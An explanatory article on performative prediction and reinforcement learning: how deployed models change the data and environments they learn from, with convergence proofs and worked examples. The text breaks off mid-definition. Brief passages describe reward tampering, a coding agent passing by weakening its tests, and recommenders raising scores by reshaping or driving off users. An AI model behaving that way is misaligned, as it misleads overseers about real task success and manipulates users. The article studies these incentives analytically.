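# Deployed AI agents that change the environment they learn from

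## The assumption that an agent's world is independent of the agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The usual mathematics treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed laws. The agent can move around in that environment and use things up, but it cannot change how the environment works or how its reward is determined. A chess program fits this description well because its moves cannot change the rules or what counts as a win.

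Many deployed systems fit this assumption less well. Hardt (2026) gives the reason in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*: "The model moves the data." His examples include election polls, credit scores, online recommendations, traffic estimates, chatbots and AI assistants. In each case, people respond to the system's output, and their response can change the outcome. Developers then train the next version on data that the last version helped to produce. Whether guarantees proved for a fixed world still hold for these systems depends on what "fixed" means in the proofs.

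### A robot that collects cans

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning explains it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's *state* is the charge of its battery, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, to recharge. Its *reward* is one point per can, and minus three points whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

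Two functions describe the office. For each state and action, the *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, and the *reward function* gives the expected reward. The textbook combines them into one expression, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. This probability depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, for example "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

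Suppose, for illustration, that searching brings in an average of two cans per period and waiting brings in one. Searching on a high battery leaves it low a quarter of the time, and searching on a low battery runs it flat half the time. A robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low spends four periods in five searching, and earns 1.6 points per period over the long run. A robot that always waits earns 1, and one that always searches earns about 1.17, because it sometimes runs flat and has to be rescued. The first policy is the best available, and it can be worked out from the two functions alone.

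### What the model holds fixed

The robot changes its world, since searching drains the battery, and the model allows for that. But the model assumes that the robot's policy affects only which states it visits, not the probabilities and rewards attached to each state and action. Work on *performative* reinforcement learning questions this assumption. (A policy or prediction is performative if deploying it changes the outcomes that people judge it by.) Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing frameworks don't account for the possibility that a deployed policy changes the reward function, the transition function or both. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses p_π and r_π for the transition and reward functions that hold once policy π is deployed. In this notation, an ordinary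 MDP assumes that p_π = p and r_π = r for every π.

Now suppose the office staff notice the robot's habits. If it always waits in the same spot, people start bringing it cans, and after a month waiting earns 1.8 points a period. Always waiting is now better than searching and recharging, which earns 1.6. But a robot that roams the office, and waits only now and then to see what waiting is worth, will keep measuring one can a period, because the staff never start bringing it cans. It will wrongly rank searching and recharging above always waiting, even though its measurements are accurate.

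The modeller can make the laws fixed again by adding the staff's habits to the state: waiting strengthens the habit, and the habit raises the reward. However, the robot has no sensor for habits. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) goes further and uses a model in which the environment responds to the whole history of actions and observations. Because that history only grows, the agent can never return to an earlier situation, and much of the classical theory relies on revisiting states. Adding habits or history to the state also fails if the environment responds to the policy itself, for example because somebody has read the robot's code and acts on a prediction of what it will do. That influence does not come through the robot's past actions, so a record of them cannot account for it.

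The rest of the assumption concerns the learning process. The textbook places the computation of reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how the reward is computed, but it cannot change the computation. This is a rule for building a model of the problem. It is easy to follow for a robot in an office, but when a software agent has access to the machine that scores it, somebody has to enforce the rule. The training data must also be out of the agent's reach. The agent's experience enters its records, but the agent cannot rewrite the records, change the learning algorithm or decide what else goes into the training set.

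Together, these clauses make up *agent-environment independence*, the assumption that the environment's laws, its rewards and the learning process do not depend on which policy is deployed, except through the ordinary effects of actions.

Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict outcomes from labelled examples, has a stricter counterpart. Each example z is a pair of features and outcome, and the theory takes the examples to be independent draws from one fixed distribution D. The risk of a model with parameters θ is its average loss on that distribution,

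Risk(θ, D) = E_{z∼D}[ℓ(θ; z)],

and θ has no influence on D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying θ, and call the function from models to distributions the *distribution map*. The classical assumption is that this map is constant. So a supervised model may not have even the kind of influence that the robot has over its battery. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, draw attention to the contrast. Reinforcement learning encourages an agent to change its inputs when that improves its score. Supervised learning excludes such changes in theory, while in practice the opportunity often remains.

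### The guarantees that depend on it

Convergence is the most familiar result that relies on this assumption. In an MDP, the optimal value of a state is the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state that any action can achieve. This is the Bellman optimality equation. Its fixed point is the optimal value function, which determines the best policy. Learning algorithms can approach this fixed point because it doesn't change as the agent learns.

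*Regret* bounds limit how much reward a learner loses compared with the best single policy in hindsight. The comparison assumes that the environment would have followed the same rules under that other policy. This assumption fails in the office with observant staff, where the robot that always waits would have earned 1.8 a period, but the estimate from the roaming robot's records is 1.

Generalisation bounds relate a model's performance on a sample to its performance on new cases. For one model chosen in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average loss on 10,000 independent test cases within about 0.014 of the true risk, with 95% probability. This risk is the expected loss on the distribution that produced the test cases, so the bound does not cover the distribution that deployment will produce.

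A *coverage* guarantee means that the range given with each prediction contains the truth, say, 90% of the time. Such guarantees usually require new cases to be exchangeable with earlier ones, meaning that the cases' order of arrival carries no information.

The last guarantee is closer to an argument than a theorem. If no available action can alter how the reward is computed, the agent has nothing to gain from *reward tampering*, which means raising the measured reward by changing the process that computes or informs it rather than by doing the intended task.

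### Four ways in which deployment breaks it

People react to predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, the loan becomes harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it up.

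The text a system generates also enters later training sets. For example, someone posts a product review written by a chatbot, and a developer collects it along with other web pages to train the next model. This happens even if no reader reacts to the text.

Recommenders change the users they learn from. Krueger and colleagues consider a system scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and their departure can register as an improvement in the recommender's accuracy.

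Finally, some agents can change the process that rewards them. For example, a coding agent may be rewarded when a set of tests passes and also have permission to edit those tests. It can then get the same score by fixing the program or by weakening the tests.

| What happens after deployment | Clause that fails in an MDP | Clause that fails in supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| People react to predictions | The reward function is the same under every policy; sometimes the transition function too | The relation between features and outcomes is fixed |
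| The system's text enters later training sets | The training data are out of the agent's reach | The examples are independent draws from one fixed source |
| A recommender changes its users | The transition and reward functions are the same under every policy | The mix of users and their tastes are fixed |
| An agent acts on the process that rewards it | The reward computation is out of the agent's reach | The labels are out of the model's reach |

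A single product can do several of these things at once, and the loop can be short. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handled more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. After deploying a model, they needed one and a half to two hours to collect the data for its next update. Most large language model providers release new models only every few months.

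### Drift that would happen anyway

*Self-induced shift* is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own outputs. Krueger and colleagues, who named it "auto-induced distributional shift", contrast it with a change the system didn't cause, such as snow on the roads when a crash predictor has learned only from summer data. Fybish and Susnjak draw the same distinction in hospitals. An ageing population changes which patients arrive regardless of the hospital's software, but a triage system may itself change which patients arrive and when.

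Independent drift and self-induced shift call for different mathematics. If the world drifts by itself, all candidate models would face the same data on any given day, so recent data can rank them. Under self-induced shift, each candidate would face different data, but records exist only for the deployed one. Theory written for drift therefore does not simply carry over. According to *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024), existing work on changing environments typically assumes a limited amount of change that does not depend on the policy.

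An agent's effect on outcomes is hard to separate in practice from what would have happened anyway, because both appear in the same data. Hardt analyses a simple case in which the outcome depends partly on a stable signal and partly on the prediction itself. If nothing else changes, two successive rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the size of the prediction's effect. If the signal or the effect also varies over time, the same calculation can't isolate the effect without further assumptions about how they vary.

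Some of the influences that the literature lists under this heading do not break the independence assumption. Behdin and colleagues cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching system moves a driver each time it assigns a ride and so changes which matches are possible next. This makes learning harder, but if the state includes the drivers' positions, it is the same kind of effect as the robot draining its battery. Self-induced shift is also not always harmful. A collision alarm that works makes its own warnings false by helping to prevent the collisions, and Krueger and colleagues count that as the desired result.

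### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists and sociologists described this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, his reason was that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that changed the outcome. Twenty years later, Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. He contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. His definition covers only beliefs that are false at first and become true because people act on them; a footnote calls the reverse case, a prediction that defeats itself, a "suicidal prophecy". Merton also explained that such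 errors last because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right all along, much as the roaming robot's measurements of waiting seem to prove it right.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered the pessimists with a fixed-point argument. Let R(P) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction P, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Then R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so if R is continuous, R(P) = P for some P, and that forecast comes true when published. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that to find this forecast the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not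 exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, took up the same problem for policies. Economists were estimating the parameters of an economy from past data and then simulating new government policies with those parameters held fixed. But the parameters summarise decisions by people who take policy into account, so they change when policy does. A government might see higher inflation go with higher output for years and decide to raise inflation permanently; in Lucas's model suppliers come to expect the higher rate, and the gain in output disappears. His parameters depend on the policy rule just as p_π and r_π depend on π. Lucas concluded that economists could still evaluate policies, but only by comparing known, settled rules whose effects on behaviour they could estimate.

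### Four views of what follows

Researchers in performative prediction hold that *retraining* (repeatedly fitting a new model to the data produced under the last one and deploying it) settles into a stable state if the model's influence is weak enough. The stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, though another model might do better on the data it would itself produce. A second view, from work on generative models, is that models trained over generations on the output of earlier models can lose quality or diversity. A third view, common in AI safety, is that influence over one's own training is an incentive problem, and that researchers should study which ways of scoring better exist and which of them a training method leads the learner to find. A fourth view is that the mistake was to draw a boundary between agent and environment, and that an adequate theory has to place the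 agent inside the world it reasons about.

Researchers who hold these views disagree about some questions of fact, such as how much recommenders really change people and whether trained systems use their influence when nobody has told them to. They also disagree about whether a stable outcome is a good one, and about how much of each guarantee still holds when one of its conditions fails. Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they mostly study different systems: predictive models with well-behaved losses, generators of text and images, small test environments for learning agents, and idealised reasoners. The views are also partly compatible. Hardt applies his analysis of retraining to language models as well, and finds conditions under which a mixture of real and generated data keeps the loop stable. A recommender might also reach a stable state by making its users easier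 to predict, and then the first and third views would both be right about it.

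## The view that retraining settles into a stable state

Researchers in performative prediction hold that retraining often settles into a stable state, even though every new model changes the data again. This happens when each round changes the model less than the round before, until refitting returns the model already in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved the first general result of this kind in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field. Much of the later work is about how far the result still holds when a model strongly influences its own data.

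### Stable and optimal models

The distribution map D gives, for each model θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that deploying θ produces. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants know how much weight the bank's model puts on each feature. To look safer, they adjust the features they can control, such as the number of open credit lines, each in proportion to its weight. When the bank changes the weights, the same people therefore submit different applications. Outside a simulation, the developer doesn't know D and can only deploy a model and collect the resulting data.

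Because the data depend on the model, "the best model" can mean two things. A stable model θ_S has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ.

An optimal model θ_O has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would produce:

θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

In the first formula the data stay fixed as θ varies, while in the second they change with θ. Risk(θ, D(θ)) is called *performative risk*.

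Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The forecaster sees a feature X, which is +1 or −1, and announces that the probability of heads is ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where the last term is the effect of the forecast. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is +1, the stable model forecasts 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. It is overconfident, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable.

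Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects by comparing a new model θ with the model φ that is currently deployed:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how well θ fits present data, and they call lowering it *learning*. The bracketed term measures how much the loss changes because θ moves the data, and they call lowering it *steering*. Retraining minimizes only the first term. The optimal coin forecaster fits present data less well but makes the coin more predictable.

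Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that a developer can refit on the data the deployed model has produced and see whether any other model does better on that data. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would need to know what data every other candidate would produce.

### Why weak influence makes retraining converge

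Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest loss on D(θ), so that one round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ). The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. The distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε times the distance between θ and φ. The distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
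- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature as a function of the parameters. A loss with a large γ is like a steep bowl, whose lowest point moves little when something tilts it.

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the initial distance. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about a thousand.

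The proof compares what retraining does to two different models, θ and φ. On the data D(φ), the best model is G(φ), so the gradient there is zero. Now replace D(φ) with D(θ). The data move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the gradient at G(φ) is now at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. But on D(θ) the lowest point is G(θ), and because the curvature is at least γ, the gradient at G(φ) must be at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. Together these bounds give

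‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

When the ratio is below 1, retraining therefore brings any two models closer together by at least a fixed factor. Such a map is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it leaves exactly one point unchanged. Taking φ to be that point gives the rate of convergence.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose that θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is εθ, and the loss is yθ. For any fixed nonzero y, this loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. From any starting point except 0, retraining ends up alternating between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. In ordinary supervised learning, a lack of curvature generally only slows training.

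### Watch time on a video platform

Hardt gives a simple example of a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. Let f* be what Hardt calls the *stable signal*, the part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the prediction, such as the part due to the video's quality. Let b be the feedback strength, the share of the prediction that is added to the watch time. If the platform predicts p, the average watch time is f* + b·p.

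The platform refits by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction, which discourages large predictions. The best fit is then

next prediction = (f* + b·p)/(1 + δ).

Here the ratio εβ/γ is |b|/(1 + δ), because b is the sensitivity and the penalty adds curvature. The table shows what happens to a video with f* = 1 minute when the first prediction is 0.

| | b = 0.5, no penalty | b = 1.5, no penalty | b = 1.5, δ = 1 |
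|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After 2 rounds | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| After 3 rounds | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| After 4 rounds | 1.875 | 8.125 | 1.37 |
| Limit of the predictions | 2 | none | 2 |
| Watch time at that limit | 2 | none | 4 |

With weak feedback, the distance to the limit halves every round. The final prediction is accurate, although people watch for twice as long as they would on the video's merits alone. With strong feedback and no penalty, each round raises the prediction by more than the last. Adding the penalty makes the predictions settle, but they settle too low, with the platform predicting two minutes when people watch for four.

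Without the penalty, a stable prediction does exist for b = 1.5, but retraining moves away from it. That prediction is f*/(1 − b) = −2, since predicting −2 gives a watch time of 1 − 3 = −2. A negative watch time is impossible, and a platform that used this solution for all its videos would rank the best ones last. Adding a penalty therefore changes the problem, and retraining settles on the solution to the new one. The change is an improvement in this example, but it may not be in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a penalty strong enough to force convergence can remove the meaningful solutions.

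Hardt shows more generally that, for any positive b, the predictions converge to f*/(1 + δ − b) if the penalty is greater than b − 1. This limit is the stable signal multiplied by the same positive number for every video. Retraining therefore recovers the signal's direction but not its scale, so the platform learns which videos are better but not how long people would watch them on merit. If the platform only needs a ranking, it can rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction under any positive feedback, unless the predictions start exactly opposite to the signal.

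He gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on how the platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, and concludes that retraining will still settle on quality. Each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing nine tenths of the initial error would take 22 rounds.

All of this assumes that the best new prediction is an affine function of the deployed one, meaning a constant plus a multiple of it. This includes yes-or-no outcomes with the usual logistic loss, where the probability can follow an S-shaped curve as long as its log-odds are affine. The ranking result also needs b to be the same for all videos. Suppose one video has a merit of 1 and b = 0.5, and another has a merit of 0.8 but gains more from prominence, with b = 0.7. Without a penalty, their predictions converge to 2 and 2.67, so the platform ranks the worse video first. Hardt's formulas cover this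 case, and retraining still converges, but no longer to the direction of f*.

### When a single stable model does not exist or is hard to find

People and institutions often react to predictions abruptly. A school may offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff. In an extreme version, a student graduates only with help, and gets help only if the prediction is below one half. If the model predicts 0 (dropping out), the student gets help and graduates. The retrained model predicts 1 (graduating) for the next such student, who gets no help and drops out. The prediction then returns to 0, and retraining alternates between the two forever. Perdomo and colleagues give this example in abstract form. It has no stable model, because every prediction below one half leads to an outcome of 1 and every other prediction leads to an outcome of 0. The optimal prediction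 is one half.

Such thresholds are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff for receiving help. With such a jump, no finite ε bounds the distribution map's sensitivity, so the contraction theorem doesn't apply.

Without such jumps, a stable model exists under mild conditions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters stay within a closed and bounded range, and the sensitivity is finite, however large. Their proof doesn't give a practical way to find the model, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that there may be no practical way. Once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution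 always exists but may be hard to find. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and they include finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A fast algorithm for any complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, which computer scientists think is unlikely.

The number 1 matters here for a simple reason. Anagnostides and colleagues choose a loss for which the best fit is just the average outcome. If g(θ) is the average outcome that θ produces, then retraining replaces θ with g(θ), and a stable model is a fixed point of g. Now take any hard fixed-point problem, with a function T, and let

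g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

This g has the same fixed points as T. When λ is small, g hardly moves θ, and the ratio εβ/γ is barely above 1. But a smaller λ requires a more precise solution, and fast algorithms exist if the ratio exceeds 1 by a small enough amount for the required precision.

A second result limits any method that learns by retraining, whatever its computing power. In each round, a developer deploys any model they choose and sees which model best fits the resulting data. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a stable state grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

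The hardness result holds even for squared loss and an affine distribution map, which looks like Hardt's setting, but in the hard cases each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. Without such limits, a developer who knows the affine map can find a stable model by solving a system of linear equations. With them, the developer also has to work out which parameters end up at a limit, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The hard cases are constructed worst cases, so they do not show that feedback on real platforms is this hard to stabilise.

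### Randomising over several models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by no longer requiring a single model. The developer keeps several models and draws one at random each time. Such a mixture μ is stable, up to a gap τ, if no single alternative θ′ would have done better by more than τ on the data that the mixture produces:

average of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ average of Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + τ for every θ′,

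where both averages are over models θ drawn from μ.

To find a stable mixture, the developer runs a *no-regret* algorithm. This is a learning rule whose average loss approaches, or beats, that of the best fixed model in hindsight, even if an adversary picks the data after seeing each model. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is an example when the loss is convex. The developer deploys each of the algorithm's models θ_1, …, θ_T in turn, collects a data point z_t from D(θ_t), and at the end draws from all T models with equal probability. On average over the data, the stability gap of this mixture is at most the total regret divided by T.

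The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary alternative θ′. The advantage of θ′ over the mixture is the average, over the T rounds, of the expected difference in loss between θ_t and θ′ on D(θ_t). Replacing each expectation with the difference on the actual data point z_t introduces an error that is zero on average, given everything that happened before round t. The errors therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and their expected sum is zero. What remains is the regret against θ′, which is the loss the deployed models incurred minus the loss θ′ would have incurred on the same data points. The argument uses no property of D, so it holds however strongly or abruptly the data react.

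Regret compares the alternatives on data that the deployed models produced. That makes it misleading in the office with observant staff, but it is the right measure of stability, which depends on the same comparison.

In the school example, the developer can fit each new prediction to all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. If the first prediction is 0, the next ones are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. The mixture of these predictions is close to stable. It is also close to optimal, but Farina and Perdomo note that stable mixtures are not always close to optimal.

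How fast the gap shrinks depends on the loss. After T deployments, the gap is of order (log T)/T for strongly convex losses and 1/√T for losses that are only convex. At the second rate, making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many deployments. For the ordinary squared and logistic losses, a more elaborate algorithm achieves d(log T)/T, where d is the number of parameters.

The guarantee assumes that people respond to the model drawn, not to the mixture. This is plausible for the school, where whether a student gets help depends on one prediction. It is less plausible for loan applicants who prepare months ahead. If they know that the bank will pick one of ten models at random, they will prepare for all ten, and their applications won't match the data the bank collected when it deployed any one of the ten alone.

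Deployments can also be scarcer than data. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) gives an algorithm that needs only about d·log(1/τ) deployments. After each one, the developer estimates the average gradient of the loss on the new data. If the loss is convex, this gradient identifies a region of candidate models that would have done worse than the deployed model on those data, and the algorithm discards them. Once very few candidates remain, the developer can calculate how much weight to give each deployed model without further deployments. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can succeed with far fewer deployments when τ is smaller than 1/d.

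Ignoring constants, this means about 70 deployments for a model with ten parameters and a gap of 0.001, instead of the million that the 1/√T rate implies. The advantage disappears for large models. With a billion parameters, d·log(1/τ) is in the billions, whereas the bound for gradient descent does not depend directly on d.

The same paper shows when a developer can replace the mixture with one model. If the loss is strongly convex and smooth and εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a stable model with the same gap. The mixture has to meet a slightly stricter condition, which the new algorithm ensures. Deploying the average model changes the data, but the loss curves enough to make up for the change. The result holds even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where the contraction theorem fails. It doesn't extend to the school example, where the average prediction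 is close to one half. Whichever side of the cutoff that prediction falls on, all students have the same outcome, so a prediction of 0 or 1 would fit better.

The theorem on mixtures requires no conditions on how people respond, but it still requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a case with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², where the outcome z and the parameter θ both lie between 0 and 1, in which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the theorem gives no guarantee for most large models.

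### What a stable model guarantees

A stable model is already the best available fit to its own data, so the developer has no reason to retrain and the loop is predictable. The fit can still be poor. If the platform with b = 1.5 and no penalty caps its predictions at 10 minutes, retraining raises the prediction to 10 and leaves it there, although people watch for 16 minutes. The capped prediction is stable because 10 is the closest allowed value to 16.

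A stable model can also have high performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one, where K limits how fast the loss can change with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this distance can be too large to be useful, and that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In a simple version of the paper's example, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome z is 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The ratio εβ/γ is 0.75, so retraining converges. The best fit to an outcome z is θ = z, so each round multiplies θ by 0.75, shrinking it towards 0. The performative risk, however, is −0.25θ², which is lowest at 1 and −1 and highest at 0. A developer who starts with an optimal model and keeps retraining will therefore end up at the worst one, even though each new model fits the latest data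 better than the previous model did.

Miller and colleagues propose looking for the optimal model directly. They show that the performative risk is convex if εβ/γ is below one half and the distribution map meets a further condition, so a developer can find the minimum by standard methods. For some families of distribution maps, the risk can be convex even when the model's influence is strong. The developer has to learn how people respond to models other than the current one, which means deploying some of them. A lower performative risk may also come from steering people, so a stable or optimal model is not necessarily good for them.

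Finally, the basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data distribution, whichever models came before it. But users of a video platform may keep habits they formed under last year's recommendations, in which case today's data depend on the whole sequence of models.

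## What changes when the system acts over many steps

The results on retraining so far concern models that make one prediction per case. When an agent acts over many steps, deploying it can change the transitions between states as well as the rewards. If only the rewards change, randomising over several policies still leads to a stable state, as it does in supervised learning, but part of that guarantee fails if the transitions change too.

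### A decision process for every policy

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, each policy π has its own MDP, M(π), with transitions p_π and rewards r_π but the same states and actions. A self-driving car's policy, for example, may change how pedestrians behave around the car.

Let V(π′, M(π)) be the average total reward of policy π′ in the environment that π produces. Each further step multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, which has nothing to do with the curvature γ of the previous section. The definitions of stable and optimal carry over:

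π_S maximises V(π, M(π_S)) over all π,

π_O maximises V(π, M(π)) over all π.

The stable policy and the optimal policy can differ even with a single state. Suppose an agent chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and that a yields a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and b yields 0.5 + 0.2θ. Whenever θ is above zero, b yields more, so retraining leads the agent to stop choosing a. Both actions then yield 0.5, so the stable policy earns a reward of 0.5 per step. The optimal policy chooses a with probability 0.25 and earns an average of 0.525.

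### Retraining with a penalty

The contraction argument needs a curved objective, and the usual objective in reinforcement learning has no curvature. If d(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, the total reward is the sum of d(s, a)·r(s, a), which is linear in d. A tiny change in the rewards can therefore switch the best policy from one action to another. To prevent such jumps, the paper subtracts a penalty and has the learner maximise

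Σ d(s, a)·r(s, a) − (λ/2)·Σ d(s, a)².

The penalty favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. The paper also assumes that the rewards and transitions change by at most ε_r and ε_p times the change in d. With S states, retraining then converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

λ > 12·S^{3/2}·(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

Unlike in supervised learning, the set of candidates changes every round, because the transitions determine which patterns of visits are possible. This complicates the proof, so the paper works with the dual problem, an equivalent formulation whose set of candidates stays fixed.

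The condition is very demanding. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.001, λ has to exceed about 197,000. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total reward is at most 10, so a penalty that large would make the learner spread its visits almost regardless of reward. Much smaller penalties worked in the paper's simulations, in which one agent steered through a grid and others could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the other agents adapted smoothly to the learner's policy but not when they reacted sharply. The paper also proves that, with a suitable λ, the stable policy's reward approaches the optimal reward as the sensitivities shrink to zero. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* extends the approach to certain problems with very many states.

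### Environments that adjust slowly

In the office with observant staff, people took a month to change their habits. A developer who retrained the robot every week would fit each policy to an office still responding to earlier policies. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) model this in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* by letting each round's environment depend on the deployed policy and the previous environment. They assume both influences are weak enough for the environment to settle if the developer keeps deploying the same policy.

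The developer can then wait several rounds before retraining and use only the last round's data. This takes fewer retrainings, though possibly more rounds in total. Waiting also allows a smaller penalty if the environment responds weakly to the policy but changes slowly. Rank and colleagues' method also delays retraining, but it combines data from all rounds since the last update and takes more samples from the recent ones. In a similar grid simulation, this method settled fastest.

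### Aiming for the optimal policy

Two papers from 2025 are about finding the optimal policy rather than the stable one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives the first method that provably finds it in polynomial time. The developer tries pairs of policies made by applying small, opposite changes to the current one, and measures how much reward each policy earns in the environment that policy produces. The developer then uses the differences in reward to decide which way to adjust the current policy.

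The guarantee holds only if the environment responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and a penalty on predictable behaviour outweighs the environment's response. The resulting policy is optimal for the penalised reward. The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires evaluating about 16 times as many policies. On a live system, each evaluation means deploying a policy and waiting for people to respond.

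In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) calculate how a policy's effect on its environment changes the total reward. They add two terms to the usual gradient, one for the change in rewards and one for the change in transitions. In their example, a bank's approval rate affects the credit scores of later applicants, so the best cutoff for today's applicants is not the best one in the long run. The method needs a differentiable model of such responses. For one class of environments, they prove that it comes within ε + 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum. This guarantee is weak, because 1/(1 − γ) is also the highest total reward possible when each reward is at most 1. In their simulations, the method still earned clearly more reward than two retraining methods that aim for stability.

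### Local and global stability

All these results assume limits on how the environment responds. In supervised learning, Farina and Perdomo removed such limits for convex losses by randomising over several models. Mandal (2026) asks in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* whether randomising over policies also removes them for an agent. The developer draws a policy π from a mixture μ at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn.

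Mandal calls a mixture globally stable if no single alternative policy π′ would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produces. The shortfall is

global gap(μ) = max over π′ of the average of [V(π′, M(π)) − V(π, M(π))],

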